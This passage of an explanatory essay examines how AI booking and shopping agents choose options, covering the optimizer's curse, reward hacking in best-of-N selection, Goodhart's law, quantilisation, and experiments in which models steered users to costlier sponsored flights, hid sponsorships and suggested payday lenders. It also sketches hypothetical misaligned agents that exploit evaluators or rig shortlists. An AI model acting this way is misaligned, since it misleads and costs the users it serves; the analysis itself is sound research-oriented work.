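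She can also have the agent vary its query. When Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to imitate survey respondents, they reduced its error by 21% by changing the wording of each question and the order of the answers from call to call. Asking once for the whole distribution of answers worked better, cutting the error by more than half. These survey numbers don't apply to hotels, but the method is easy to copy. The agent could search for "quiet guesthouse" as well as "hotel", and sort the results by distance as well as by price. Sorting them differently also changes which listings are in the middle of the page, where Wadi and Ma's agents were least likely to open them.

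Another possibility is to use several agents with different starting points. Jang and colleagues asked five other model families for a random number, and these also had favourites, though mostly different ones (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1). Columbia Business School, summarising the research behind *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, likewise reports that models respond differently to page placement, badges, price and reviews. Two models from different companies may therefore miss different hotels. Two copies of one model might too, if only one is told that the traveller usually stays at the Grand. Giving the copies different instructions would roughly apply the idea of Ilinov and colleagues, though their theory covers choosing one agent, not combining several.

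Asking the same model to criticise its own list seems less promising. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in early attempts, telling the model to correct for bias or critique its answer did not fully remove its lean towards the ideal.

Finally, the traveller can ask what the agent ruled out and why. Morris and colleagues relied on this question to study people, and the answers passed a basic check because people reported considering more options when they had more time. The researchers asked afterwards to avoid disturbing the decision, and accepted that people might misremember. Rauba and colleagues warn that an agent's explanation may also be reconstructed after the fact, but there is less reason to wait with an agent. It can list each hotel it rejects, with the reason, while it searches, and the traveller can compare this list with the record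 of pages the agent opened.

An agent's reasons for rejecting options are often more useful than the names of those options. If it dropped 30 hotels for being more than a kilometre from the conference centre, a traveller who would happily walk two can see that it applied a filter she never asked for. The list of rejected hotels can't include any that no search returned, so she should also ask for the search queries. If they all contain the word "hotel", that explains why the agent found no guesthouses.

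## Deciding how many options the agent should compare

A wider search lets the agent compare more rooms but also gives it more chances to misjudge one. Suppose 100 rooms are equally good, and the agent overrates some and underrates others. It books the room with the highest estimate, which is almost certainly one it has overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it happens even when each estimate is right on average.

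### How much the agent overrates its choice

Suppose the agent's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of its estimates fall within 10 points of the truth. If it picks between two equally good rooms, its choice will look about 5.6 points better than it is, on average. With 10 rooms, the average overestimate is 15.4 points, and with 100 it is 25.1.

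Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *V* be a room's estimated value and *μ* its true value. "Picked" is the room the agent chooses, and "best" is the one that is truly best. Then

*V*(picked) − *μ*(picked) ≥ *V*(picked) − *μ*(best) ≥ *V*(best) − *μ*(best).

The first step holds because no room is truly worth more than the best one, and the second holds because the agent picks the highest estimate. If the estimates are right on average, the last expression averages zero, so the first must average zero or more.

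The effect is largest when the rooms are equally good. If three rooms are truly worth −10, 0 and 10, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 5.4 on average, compared with 8.5 if all three are equal. (The original paper gave 2.2 instead of 5.4 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) The effect also shrinks when the agent makes the same mistake about every room. If it thinks a whole district is quieter than it is, every room there looks better by the same amount, so the mistake doesn't affect which of them it picks.

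### Why a wider search usually still pays

The curse by itself only disappoints the traveller. If all 100 rooms are equally good, she loses nothing by getting the one the agent overrated most. We can only see whether a wider search helps her if the rooms differ in quality.

Suppose their true values also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how the room with the highest estimate compares with an average room. The last column adds a complication explained below.

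| Rooms compared | How much better the winner looks | How much better it is | How much better it is if 1 listing in 1,000 is badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 8.4 |

An estimate can be high because the room is good or because the agent has overrated it. The rooms' values and the agent's errors vary equally here, so on average each accounts for half of the top-rated room's lead over the average estimate. With 100 rooms, the traveller can expect the top-rated room to be 17.7 points worse than its estimate but still 17.7 points better than an average room. If the agent compared only 10 rooms, her expected gain over an average room would fall to 10.9 points.

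The gains shrink quickly. The second room adds 4.0 points to what she can expect, the tenth adds about 0.4, and the hundredth about 0.03. If comparing a room takes any time or money, the agent will at some point do better to stop.

### When more options make the result worse

The last column of the table assumes that one listing in 1,000 contains a mistake, such as a weekly price missing a digit, that makes its room look better than all the others. These rooms are no better than average. An agent that compares 100 rooms has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one such listing, and an agent that compares 1,000 has a 63% chance. With these mistakes included, the best number to compare is between 100 and 200. A trial with 20 rooms would probably not reveal the problem.

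*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the result depends on how common very large errors are. When the agent finds an unusually high score, either the room is very good or the error is very large. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10, an error of 50 is about 90 times rarer than one of 40, so a very high score is good evidence of a good room. If errors are "heavy-tailed", an error of 500 can be almost as common as one of 490, so a huge score is very little evidence of whether the room is worth 10 points more than another.

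Gui and colleagues assume that true values have an upper limit. With normally distributed errors, the winner's true value approaches that limit as the number of candidates grows. With errors from the Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average, which is no better than picking at random.

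An agent that picks the top-scoring option from a long list can do even worse than random if the worst options have the largest errors in their scores. For example, the worst hotels might buy the most fake reviews, so their scores vary the most and they fill the top of the list. This can happen even when the errors are normally distributed.

These results are a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how common large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign form, in which extreme measurements are more likely to come from true values than from errors. This form may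 apply to an apartment hunter in a city with a few extraordinary bargains, who should then keep looking.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the usual assumption that errors are unrelated to true values. They found that this changes little when extremes are rare in both. Extremes are also rare in the example of the bad hotels, but the result there is still worse than random, so their finding can't hold for every kind of relationship between errors and true values.

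### Choosing the best of many model outputs

Researchers have tested this most directly on language models. In "best-of-N" selection, a model writes N answers to a question, a second model, called a reward model, scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this method can perform worse as N grows and reports experiments in which it did.

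In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for true quality. They used the small models to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, quality by this measure rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the small model's scores kept rising.

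Their theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as N grows isn't correct in general. If it were, a developer could raise N until quality drops and then stop. Suppose a reward model ranks answers so that the bottom half are bad, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good, those between the 90th and 99.9th are bad, and the top 0.1% are good. The system returns a good answer 61% of the time with 3 candidates, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000. Gui and colleagues give the weaker rule that quality can't change direction more often as N grows than it does as the score rises.

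Gui and colleagues used public data to test 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with up to 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers in the top eighth by score were better than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one reward model, choosing from 2 answers worked best, and the share of correct programs was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With three others, picking the highest-scoring answer was worse than picking at random, by 7.6 to 17.1 points with 32 answers.

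The researchers used half of the questions to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. The limit improved results by 9.2 points over always using 32 answers in the six bad cases, but by less than one point across all 65 combinations. An ordinary measure of how well the reward model ranks answers predicted which cases needed a limit almost as well as their new measure.

A separate experiment shows that the input given to a scorer can affect how many options it should compare. One reward model chose from up to 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When it scored each answer together with the question, accuracy did not clearly decline as the number of candidates grew. When it scored the answer alone, accuracy was highest with 4 candidates and 6 points lower with 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder did not cause a clear decline, so the changed format may partly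 explain the drop. Similarly, an agent that scores hotels well from full listings might do badly with one-line summaries.

Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, and prove that no method does better by this measure than best-of-N with a well-chosen N, though too large an N can still do harm. The measure counts narrow and large wins equally, which matches how people usually compare answers but suits a traveller less well. She might prefer an agent that usually books slightly better rooms than she would, but she would also want to know how bad its mistakes are.

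### Options the measure was never meant for

In these experiments, the same model produces every answer, but a wider search can also bring in options of a different kind. Arbital's *Context disaster* presents the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument, labeled "more options, more problems", that the same goal can lead to good results when an agent chooses from a narrow range of options and bad results when the range widens.

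The misaligned agent in the six-room example behaves this way. If it has found only rooms A and B, it books B, worth 80 to the traveller. If it also finds C, it books C, worth 70. If it then finds E, it books E, worth 30. With each discovery, the agent books a room that it ranks higher but that is worth less to her.

In Arbital's formal statement of the condition, *U* is the AI's goal and *V* measures what people actually want, with *V* = 0 if the AI isn't run. The problem occurs when the option that scores highest on *U* has *V* > 0 if the AI searches the narrow range, but *V* < 0 if it searches the wider one.

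In Arbital's example, programmers build an AI that tries to make people smile. While it is weak, it can only do this by doing its job well. When it becomes more capable, it can also give people heroin or pull their mouths into smiles with steel fingers. The programmers might forbid each of these as it comes up, but the AI would still favour whatever produces the most smiles, so it could find a similar method they hadn't blocked.

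We can therefore infer less from an agent's good record once it has new kinds of options. Arbital compares such an inference to drawing samples from one barrel to learn about another. A hundred good hotel bookings are evidence about the next booking, but much weaker evidence about what the agent will do once it can negotiate prices by email. An agent that looks for the lowest price is fairly harmless when it can only choose among advertised prices. If it can also write to hotels, it could falsely claim a company discount.

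Yudkowsky's argument shows that such failures are possible, but not how often to expect them. Adding guesthouses to a list of hotels is unlikely to cause a failure. The risk is greater when the agent gains new kinds of action or can reach situations its designers never tested.

### Does the agent look for the evaluator's mistakes?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in a series of posts that the danger depends heavily on what the agent cares about. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* returns to an earlier comparison between two imaginary children, one who wants to come up with plans his mother would evaluate as hard work and another who wants to work hard.

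As the first child gets cleverer, he learns where his mother's judgement fails. Perhaps she overrates any plan involving the gym teacher because she finds the teacher attractive. He has a reason to look for such mistakes and exploit them. To get him to work hard, his mother would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of. The second child has no reason to look for her mistakes, because fooling her wouldn't get any work done.

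Turner then argues that an agent's values affect which plans it considers in the first place. For example, an AI that values diamonds and can predict where its own thinking will lead could look for better ways of making diamonds, or it could work through a plan that involves simulating a manipulative superintelligence. It predicts that the superintelligence would fool it into making fewer diamonds, so it doesn't pursue that plan. It will still overrate some plans by accident, just as a person choosing among three research projects might misjudge them because they were in a bad mood while thinking about the second. But it isn't looking for plans it would overrate, so these errors should usually stay small.

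Critics replied that considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because the process that produced those plans has already done some of the selecting and could favour bad ones. In the experiments on what comes to mind, for example, people thought of the foods they usually liked even when those foods didn't suit the situation. A principal therefore has to know why the agent thought of these plans as well as how many it compared.

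They also objected that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the right values. Suppose the second child values difficult work instead of learning, and takes harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. His mother thinks he is exploiting a mistake in how she raised him, but he thinks his plan is excellent. Likewise, an AI that values something slightly different from real diamonds may find a clever way to make lots of it, and by its own standards it hasn't fooled itself.

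Turner answers that values needn't be perfect. One student may care a little more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school. The critics say an evaluator may not need to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit its remaining mistakes. Part of the disagreement came from unclear wording. Turner later said the criticism applies to agents whose main or only aim is a high evaluation, not to someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun.

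By that definition, an agent that scores 60 rooms and books the best one isn't necessarily a problem, but one that mainly aims to get the traveller to press "approve" would be, especially if it also writes the description she sees. Turner seems right that it matters whether an agent is trying to exploit someone's judgement. But that distinction protects the traveller only if the agent's values are close to hers. When the misaligned agent books room E, it hasn't been fooled, because room E is the best choice by its own values.

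### Stopping at a room that is good enough

One remedy is to have the agent stop searching once it finds an acceptable option. Suppose it checks rooms like those in the table in random order and books the first one that appears at least 20 points better than average. On average, it will check about 13 rooms and book one that is actually about 13 points better than the average room. Listings with large mistakes make almost no difference, because the agent rarely sees one before it stops.

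An agent that stops early may miss a better room. By comparing 100 rooms, it would have gained about 3 more points even with the faulty listings, and between 4 and 5 more without them. The level at which it stops also has to be realistic, because an agent that stops only at a room that looks 40 points better than average will look at about 300 rooms and book a faulty listing 30% of the time. An agent that stops early can also still choose a harmful option if that option meets the level.

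### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

Another remedy, known as quantilisation, starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as the bookings that human travel agents make. The agent ranks them by its own estimates and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. This can make any particular action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was before, so

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from ordinary actions.

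If one ordinary booking in 1,000 is harmful and the agent picks at random from the top 10%, at most one in 100 of its bookings will be harmful. This holds even if the harmful booking always gets the highest score. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 ordinary bookings could make a harmful one 63% of the time. For rooms like those in the table, picking from the top 10% gets the traveller a room about 12 points better than average, compared with 17.7 points for the best of 100.

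The guarantee depends on how well someone chooses the set of ordinary actions, which leaves out an excellent guesthouse that nobody has booked before. It also depends on the fraction the agent picks from, since picking from the top 1% allows up to ten times as much harm as picking from the top 10%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* finds that when extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the average true value of the highest-scoring options falls as the fraction gets smaller.

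A similar method, "soft" best-of-N, usually returns one of the higher-scoring answers, but not always the top one. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' tests, where scores were misleading only for the top 5% of answers, it improved true quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-N when the system compared about 50 or more answers. To set how random the choice should be, they needed a sample of answers whose true quality they knew. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also stress that the results depend critically on the quality of the reward model.

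### Discounting uncertain estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism. If true values and errors are both normal, the agent should use

average value + (estimate − average value) × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of true values and *e* that of the error. In the table both are 10, so the agent should halve the winner's lead. This tells the traveller what to expect, but it doesn't change which room the agent picks, because it shrinks every room's lead by the same proportion.

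Discounting changes the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose a new guesthouse with three reviews looks 30 points better than average, with an error of 20, and a hotel with hundreds of reviews looks 15 points better, with an error of 5. After the discount, the guesthouse looks 6 points better than average and the hotel 12, so the agent should book the hotel.

The agent has to know how much rooms really vary and how large its errors are, and Ben-Haim asks where these numbers would come from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes Smith and Winkler's approach as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate such quantities from the options themselves. That works fairly well for hundreds of similar hotels. It works less well for unusual choices, and *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that the curse should be extremely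 concerning when people choose among charitable projects whose uncertainties they poorly understand. Turner adds that if the discount contains a large mistake, a very wide search will tend to find the options that benefit from that mistake.

Ben-Haim proposes choosing the option whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its usual error while the option still met a required minimum. If the traveller only needs a room of average quality, the guesthouse's estimate could be too high by 1.5 times its usual error and the hotel's by 3 times, so she should take the hotel. If she needs a room at least 12 points better than average, the multiples are 0.9 for the guesthouse and 0.6 for the hotel, so she should take the guesthouse. She doesn't need to know how much rooms vary to use this method, but her choice depends heavily on the minimum she sets.

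Researchers have made the selection rule in best-of-N more cautious. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a method that discounts uncertain scores, and Sriraman and Block give a simpler one that penalises answers too far from the model's usual ones. Both papers prove that their method's performance doesn't decline as N grows.

This caution works against the unfamiliar options that a wide search is supposed to find. The new guesthouse may really be 30 points better than average and still rank below the hotel because it has only three reviews. A phone call might help more than looking at another 50 listings. If the call cut the likely error from 20 to 5 and left the estimate at 30, the guesthouse's discounted lead would rise from 6 to 24, and the agent should book it.

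## Checking the agent's shortlist

Suppose the agent has searched widely, telephoned the guesthouse and sent the traveller three rooms to choose from. She can compare the rooms, but she can't tell from the list why the agent picked them. They may suit her best, or a hotel may be paying to be included.

### The company behind the agent

The company that deploys the agent may earn money from hotels as well as from the traveller. This deployer can be the firm that trained the model or a booking site that pays to use it. The deployer writes the system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's request and that the user normally doesn't see.

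*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because its deployer has a deal with that seller. The price is within the user's limit, and the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Under the law of agency, an agent must do everything connected with the job for the principal's benefit, and can't use the position to make a personal profit. If you send an agent to buy goods for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent can't keep the difference. Because of this duty, the principal's instructions don't have to list every possible conflict of interest.

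Riedl and Desai also discuss disclosure, meaning telling the other side of a deal whom the agent is acting for. A hotel needs this information to decide whether it wants the booking and to know who is liable if something goes wrong. Such disclosure protects the hotel more than the traveller. The rules about telling customers who paid for a recommendation come from advertising law. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that the US Federal Trade Commission has treated it as deceptive to present a ranking as objective without revealing that it depends on payment.

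It is unclear how far the duty of loyalty covers AI agents. A human agent agrees to the role and can be liable for abusing it, and Riedl and Desai stress that neither is true of software. Any duty would have to fall on a company, which might argue that its chatbot was selling on its behalf and was never the customer's agent.

### An experiment with sponsored flights

Wu and colleagues tested what models do when a deployer's interests conflict with a user's. They had 23 models act as travel assistants on a flight-booking website. In the system prompt, they named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favour them, but didn't require it to. A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to recommend one of two similar economy flights. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other between $500 and $699. The researchers picked the sponsors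 at random for each trial, so a model's bias for or against particular airlines shouldn't affect the averages.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows five of the newer models. Its last column comes from a second experiment, in which the user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. Among replies that mentioned the sponsored alternative, it gives the share that didn't say it was sponsored. The ranges cover different kinds of user and different reasoning settings.

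| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Didn't mention the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% |

If prices were spread evenly over their ranges, a user who followed Grok's recommendations would pay about $620 more per flight, on average, than one who always took the cheaper flight. With Claude, the extra cost would be about $210. Newer models may behave differently, but given this gap, a traveller can't assume that one agent will behave like another.

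Across all models, 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight didn't say it was sponsored. The model that recommended sponsors least often in the table was also the least likely to mention the sponsorship. However, Claude always gave the price and almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user asked for, whereas Grok described it more favourably about 95% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight from any model, so a user who checked every fact in these replies would have found no errors.

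The user's apparent wealth also mattered. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users with jobs such as neurosurgeon or senior attorney, and to 48.6% of those who, for example, worked in a warehouse or were single parents. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, at 62 percentage points, while Claude's was only 2. (The prompt described these users to the model, but an agent that can read someone's email could work out as much for itself.)

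Part of this gap may come from the users' reasons for travelling. The well-off users were flying to a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, while the others had urgent family, housing or work problems. In a follow-up experiment, models were told how much money the user had, and most then considered how much the extra cost would matter to that user. But when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

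More reasoning didn't reliably help. It made models 17.5 points more likely to recommend the sponsored flight to well-off users and had no clear average effect for other users. Higher reasoning effort made shopping agents less sensitive to a listing's position on the page, but a model that reasons longer about a conflict of interest may find a better argument for the sponsor.

### Disloyalty or obedience?

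These models were doing roughly what their deployer asked. One version of the system prompt told the model to try to guide customers towards the sponsors, and another said company guidelines recommended favouring them. Wu and colleagues regard these as suggestions that a model could decline, but a new employee who got them from a manager would probably treat them as instructions. Developers also train models to follow a deployer's directions within limits.

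The results on commission support this reading. When the researchers told models that the website would earn 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price, the size of the commission had a less consistent effect than the cost to the user did. If the models had been trying to make money for their deployer, the difference between 1% and 20% should have affected their choices more.

Obedience doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, however, because models didn't reliably follow a new instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. When the researchers added this instruction to the system prompt, most models recommended the sponsor less often, but many didn't stop. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. The original request to favour sponsors was still in the prompt, so these models had conflicting instructions, but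 it is hard to see why the new line would make them favour sponsors more.

The results of another experiment are harder to explain as obedience to the deployer. Users wrote that they were short of money for rent, a car repair or insulin for a brother. The system prompt included an instruction to promote two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, but only when the model believed it necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 1% of the time. The deployer's condition gave the models a reason to leave the lenders out. The models may have sincerely judged that someone who can't afford insulin needs a loan, in which case suggesting the lenders would show poor judgement rather than disloyalty to the user.

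For flights, most of the evidence suggests that the model is obeying its deployer. The traveller loses the same amount whether the model is obeying or judging badly on its own, but the remedy differs. If it is obeying, the deployer can fix much of the problem by deleting a sentence from its instructions, and a law that makes deployers responsible gives them a reason to do so. If the model's own judgment is bad, someone has to retrain or replace it.

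### Choices without a sponsor's instructions

Agents can also choose badly when nobody has asked them to favour anyone. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tests this with ACES, a simulated online shop where the agent sees eight products of the same kind, such as mousepads or toothpastes, and buys one. Between trials, the researchers shuffle the products' positions, vary their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly attach labels such as "sponsored" or "overall pick". Because the labels are random, the researchers can separate a label's effect from that of the product's quality.

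The main figures are for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a typical product, a "sponsored" label reduced the chance of a sale from 10% to between 8% and 9%. An "overall pick" label, which is the shop's own endorsement, raised it from 10% to between 20% and 43%. Position had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. With these models, a product in the top row could cost about twice as much as it would in the second row and sell equally well. The labels shifted sales in the same directions with the later models GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

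Agents avoid sponsored products in ACES, but many recommended them in the flight experiment, probably because the promotion came from a different source. In ACES, the label is part of the page, and the agent treats it as an advertisement. In the flight experiment, the agent's own deployer asked it to recommend sponsored products. An agent may therefore discount other companies' advertising while passing on its deployer's.

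The agents also concentrated their purchases on a few products and often never bought some of the others. This may be reasonable, because an agent that knew only that it was buying for a typical person may have had good reasons to prefer one mousepad. But when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, the bestselling office lamp and toilet paper both changed, and one fitness watch's share of sales fell by 25 percentage points. The preview version had slightly avoided the top row, while the final version favoured it. A product's popularity with agents is weak evidence of its quality if the bestseller changes with the model while the products stay the same.

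Sellers can take advantage of these habits. The researchers had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In three quarters of the cases this made no significant difference, but in one case it raised the product's share of sales by almost 24 percentage points. A hotel could therefore get onto the traveller's shortlist just by describing its rooms in words that suit her agent, without paying anyone.

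Telling the agent what matters helped with some of this. When the researchers asked it to ignore position and prioritize price, it became much more sensitive to price, and the shop's endorsement lost most of its influence. Asking it only to ignore position had no significant effect on two of the three models.

### A correct ranking can still leave a buyer worse off

Even if the agent ranks every room correctly, the traveller may choose badly from its shortlist. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products of different quality. It compares an assistant that shows each buyer the two products that suit them best with an agent that picks the best one and asks for approval. Both know exactly how much each buyer values quality.

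The buyers are less reliable. When they compare two products, they pay too much attention to whichever of price and quality differs more in proportion. If price stands out, a product seems to offer a gain of

*δ* × value − price,

where value is what the product is worth to the buyer in money, and *δ* is between ½ and 1. The true gain is value minus price, so a lower *δ* means a larger distortion.

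For example, suppose the traveller uses a booking site that offers only the Grand and a hostel. The site then adds an AI assistant that can also find a guesthouse elsewhere, and the new competition lowers the Grand's price. The table uses *δ* = ½, the strongest distortion the paper considers. Its prices are invented to illustrate the model's rule for how people choose, not from the paper or real buyers.

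| Shown to her | Value to her | Price | True gain | Gain as it seems to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: the Grand | €300 | €135 | €165 | **€15** |
| Before: the hostel | €60 | €24 | €36 | €6 |
| After: the Grand | €300 | €120 | €180 | €30 |
| After: the guesthouse | €210 | €60 | €150 | **€45** |

Before she had the assistant, she booked the Grand and gained €165. The assistant correctly ranks the Grand first and the guesthouse second. But the Grand costs twice as much as the guesthouse and is worth less than one and a half times as much to her, so the price stands out to her and she books the guesthouse, gaining €150. She is €15 worse off than before, even though the Grand is still on her list and now costs €15 less. An agent that chose for her would have booked the Grand, for a gain of €180.

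She would make this mistake at any *δ* below two thirds. If the assistant had shown her the Grand beside the hostel instead, she would have booked the Grand. So a worse second option can lead to a better choice. But an assistant that hid the guesthouse for this reason would be manipulating her, and it would need to predict her mistakes very well. It would probably do better to show both rooms and point out what the extra €60 buys.

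Guo and colleagues find that buyers as a group still gain from the assistant in a market like this one, because most prices fall and some people discover a product they prefer. This result comes from a theoretical model of how people would respond to such shortlists, not from an experiment.

### Choosing between a shortlist and a decision

In the model, an agent that decides for the buyer avoids this mistake, because the buyer never compares two products. But when everyone uses such agents, sellers of better products can sometimes charge more, because the agents give quality its full weight. Buyers as a group can then be worse off than without AI. One traveller's decision to delegate won't change hotel prices, so in the model she is better off letting the agent decide at the prices she faces.

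That advice holds only if the agent knows her tastes perfectly and ignores what the platform earns. People have difficulty describing their preferences, which casts doubt on the first condition, and the flight experiment gives good reason to doubt the second.

A shortlist gives her some protection when the agent's objective differs from hers. Suppose all six rooms from the earlier example are free. If the misaligned agent chooses the room itself, it books E, which is worth 30 to her. If it instead shows her its three favourites, E, C and D, she picks C, which is worth 70.

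If she asks for two rooms, a more cunning agent favoring E can show her E beside F, which is worth nothing to her, and she picks E. If she asks for three, at least one must be worth more to her than E, so this no longer works. The agent then does best for itself by including C, and she gets 70. She would have to ask for five rooms to get B, worth 80, and for all six to get A.

Asking for more rooms therefore limits what a misaligned agent can do, as long as she can judge the rooms herself. But it also gives her more chances to make a mistake when comparing them. A shortlist is the better choice when she doubts the agent's motives and can easily see what each room is worth. If she has good evidence that the agent shares her preferences, and she tends to fixate on price, she may do better to let it decide.

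### How to test a shortlist

People are bad at noticing when an agent steers them. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon, and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Those who shopped with a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search, without buying better-rated products. Spending rose most, by more than €1 on average, with a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people towards expensive items. The shoppers didn't notice the steering, although chatbot users trusted their tool less than search users trusted theirs. Zac and Gal think lawmakers should consider requiring AI intermediaries to act in users' interests, much as the duty of loyalty requires human agents to do.

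Until then, a better way to check a shortlist is to change one thing at a time and see whether the list changes. A traveller can do this on a small scale, and a consumer organisation or regulator can do it on a much larger one. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides open tools for such controlled tests and reports that agents' choices were strongly biased.

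The tester should start by sending exactly the same request several times, each in a new conversation with the agent's memory turned off. This shows how much the shortlist varies by chance. Even an agent that gives the same three hotels every time may be biased, because the same bias could affect every shortlist.

Next, she should shuffle the options. The easiest way is to copy the search results into a document and give the agent the same listings in different orders. With eight rooms, she can move the last one to the top after each run, so that after eight runs every room has been in every position once. If the agent keeps picking whichever room is near the top, it is responding to position. She can also use these runs to choose a room, by taking the one the agent picks most often. Because the agent gets the full text of every listing, this doesn't test which listings it would have opened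 by itself. Wadi and Ma found effects of position at that step too. To test it, she would have to let the agent search the site with the results sorted in different ways.

Removing sponsorship is harder. Even if she deletes the "sponsored" label from a copied listing, the system prompt may still contain a line about sponsors that she can't see or remove. She can instead give the same listings to an agent from a company that earns nothing from hotels, ideally one that uses the same model. If only the booking site's agent keeps recommending the same expensive chain, the site's instructions are a likely cause. A regulator with access to the system prompt could remove the line about sponsors and run the test again. It could also swap the sponsors' names, as Wu and colleagues did, to check whether the agent is recommending a good hotel that happens to be a sponsor.

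It is also worth asking the agent whether anyone paid for a place on the list. The flight experiment measured only what models disclosed without being asked, so it doesn't show how honestly they would answer.

The tester should then compare the shortlist with the full list of rooms the search returned. Whether a quiet room is worth an extra €20 is a matter of judgment, so she should first look for omitted rooms that beat a shortlisted one on everything she can check. If the agent left out a guesthouse that is cheaper, closer and better rated than a hotel it included, no reasonable trade-off between price, distance and rating explains the omission. The $425 offer in Riedl and Desai's example would be missing in the same way. The agent may still have an innocent reason, such as a review that mentioned building work next door or a suspected mistake in the price. In ACES, agents sometimes rejected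 the best offer because they took its low price for an error.

The remaining difficulty is telling bias from chance. Suppose a hotel makes the shortlist in 6 of 10 runs with its "sponsored" label and in 4 of 10 without it. Even if the label had no effect, a gap at least that large would come up about two times in three. A gap as large as 10 of 10 runs with the label and 3 of 10 without it would come up by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The table gives the number of runs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

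| How often the hotel makes the list in the two versions | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

A traveller with an hour to spare can therefore catch only a large bias. A company or regulator can run the larger tests cheaply and should look for smaller effects, because a 10-point bias that one traveller would never notice could affect thousands of bookings a day.

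The tester should also decide beforehand what to measure, such as the average price of the shortlisted rooms or the share that belong to one chain, because if she checks 20 hotels separately, on average one will appear to have gained or lost by chance. She should repeat the test whenever the company changes the model. When the ACES researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 after about two months, both models chose almost as they had before. But from one version of Gemini to the next, the agent's preference between rows of the page reversed.

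## Telling a missing option from a difference in preferences

Suppose the traveller has tested whether sponsorship or page position affects her agent's choices and found nothing wrong. The agent books room C, and she later learns that room A, which she would have preferred, was available. As in the six-room example, the agent may have missed A, or it may have considered A and preferred C.

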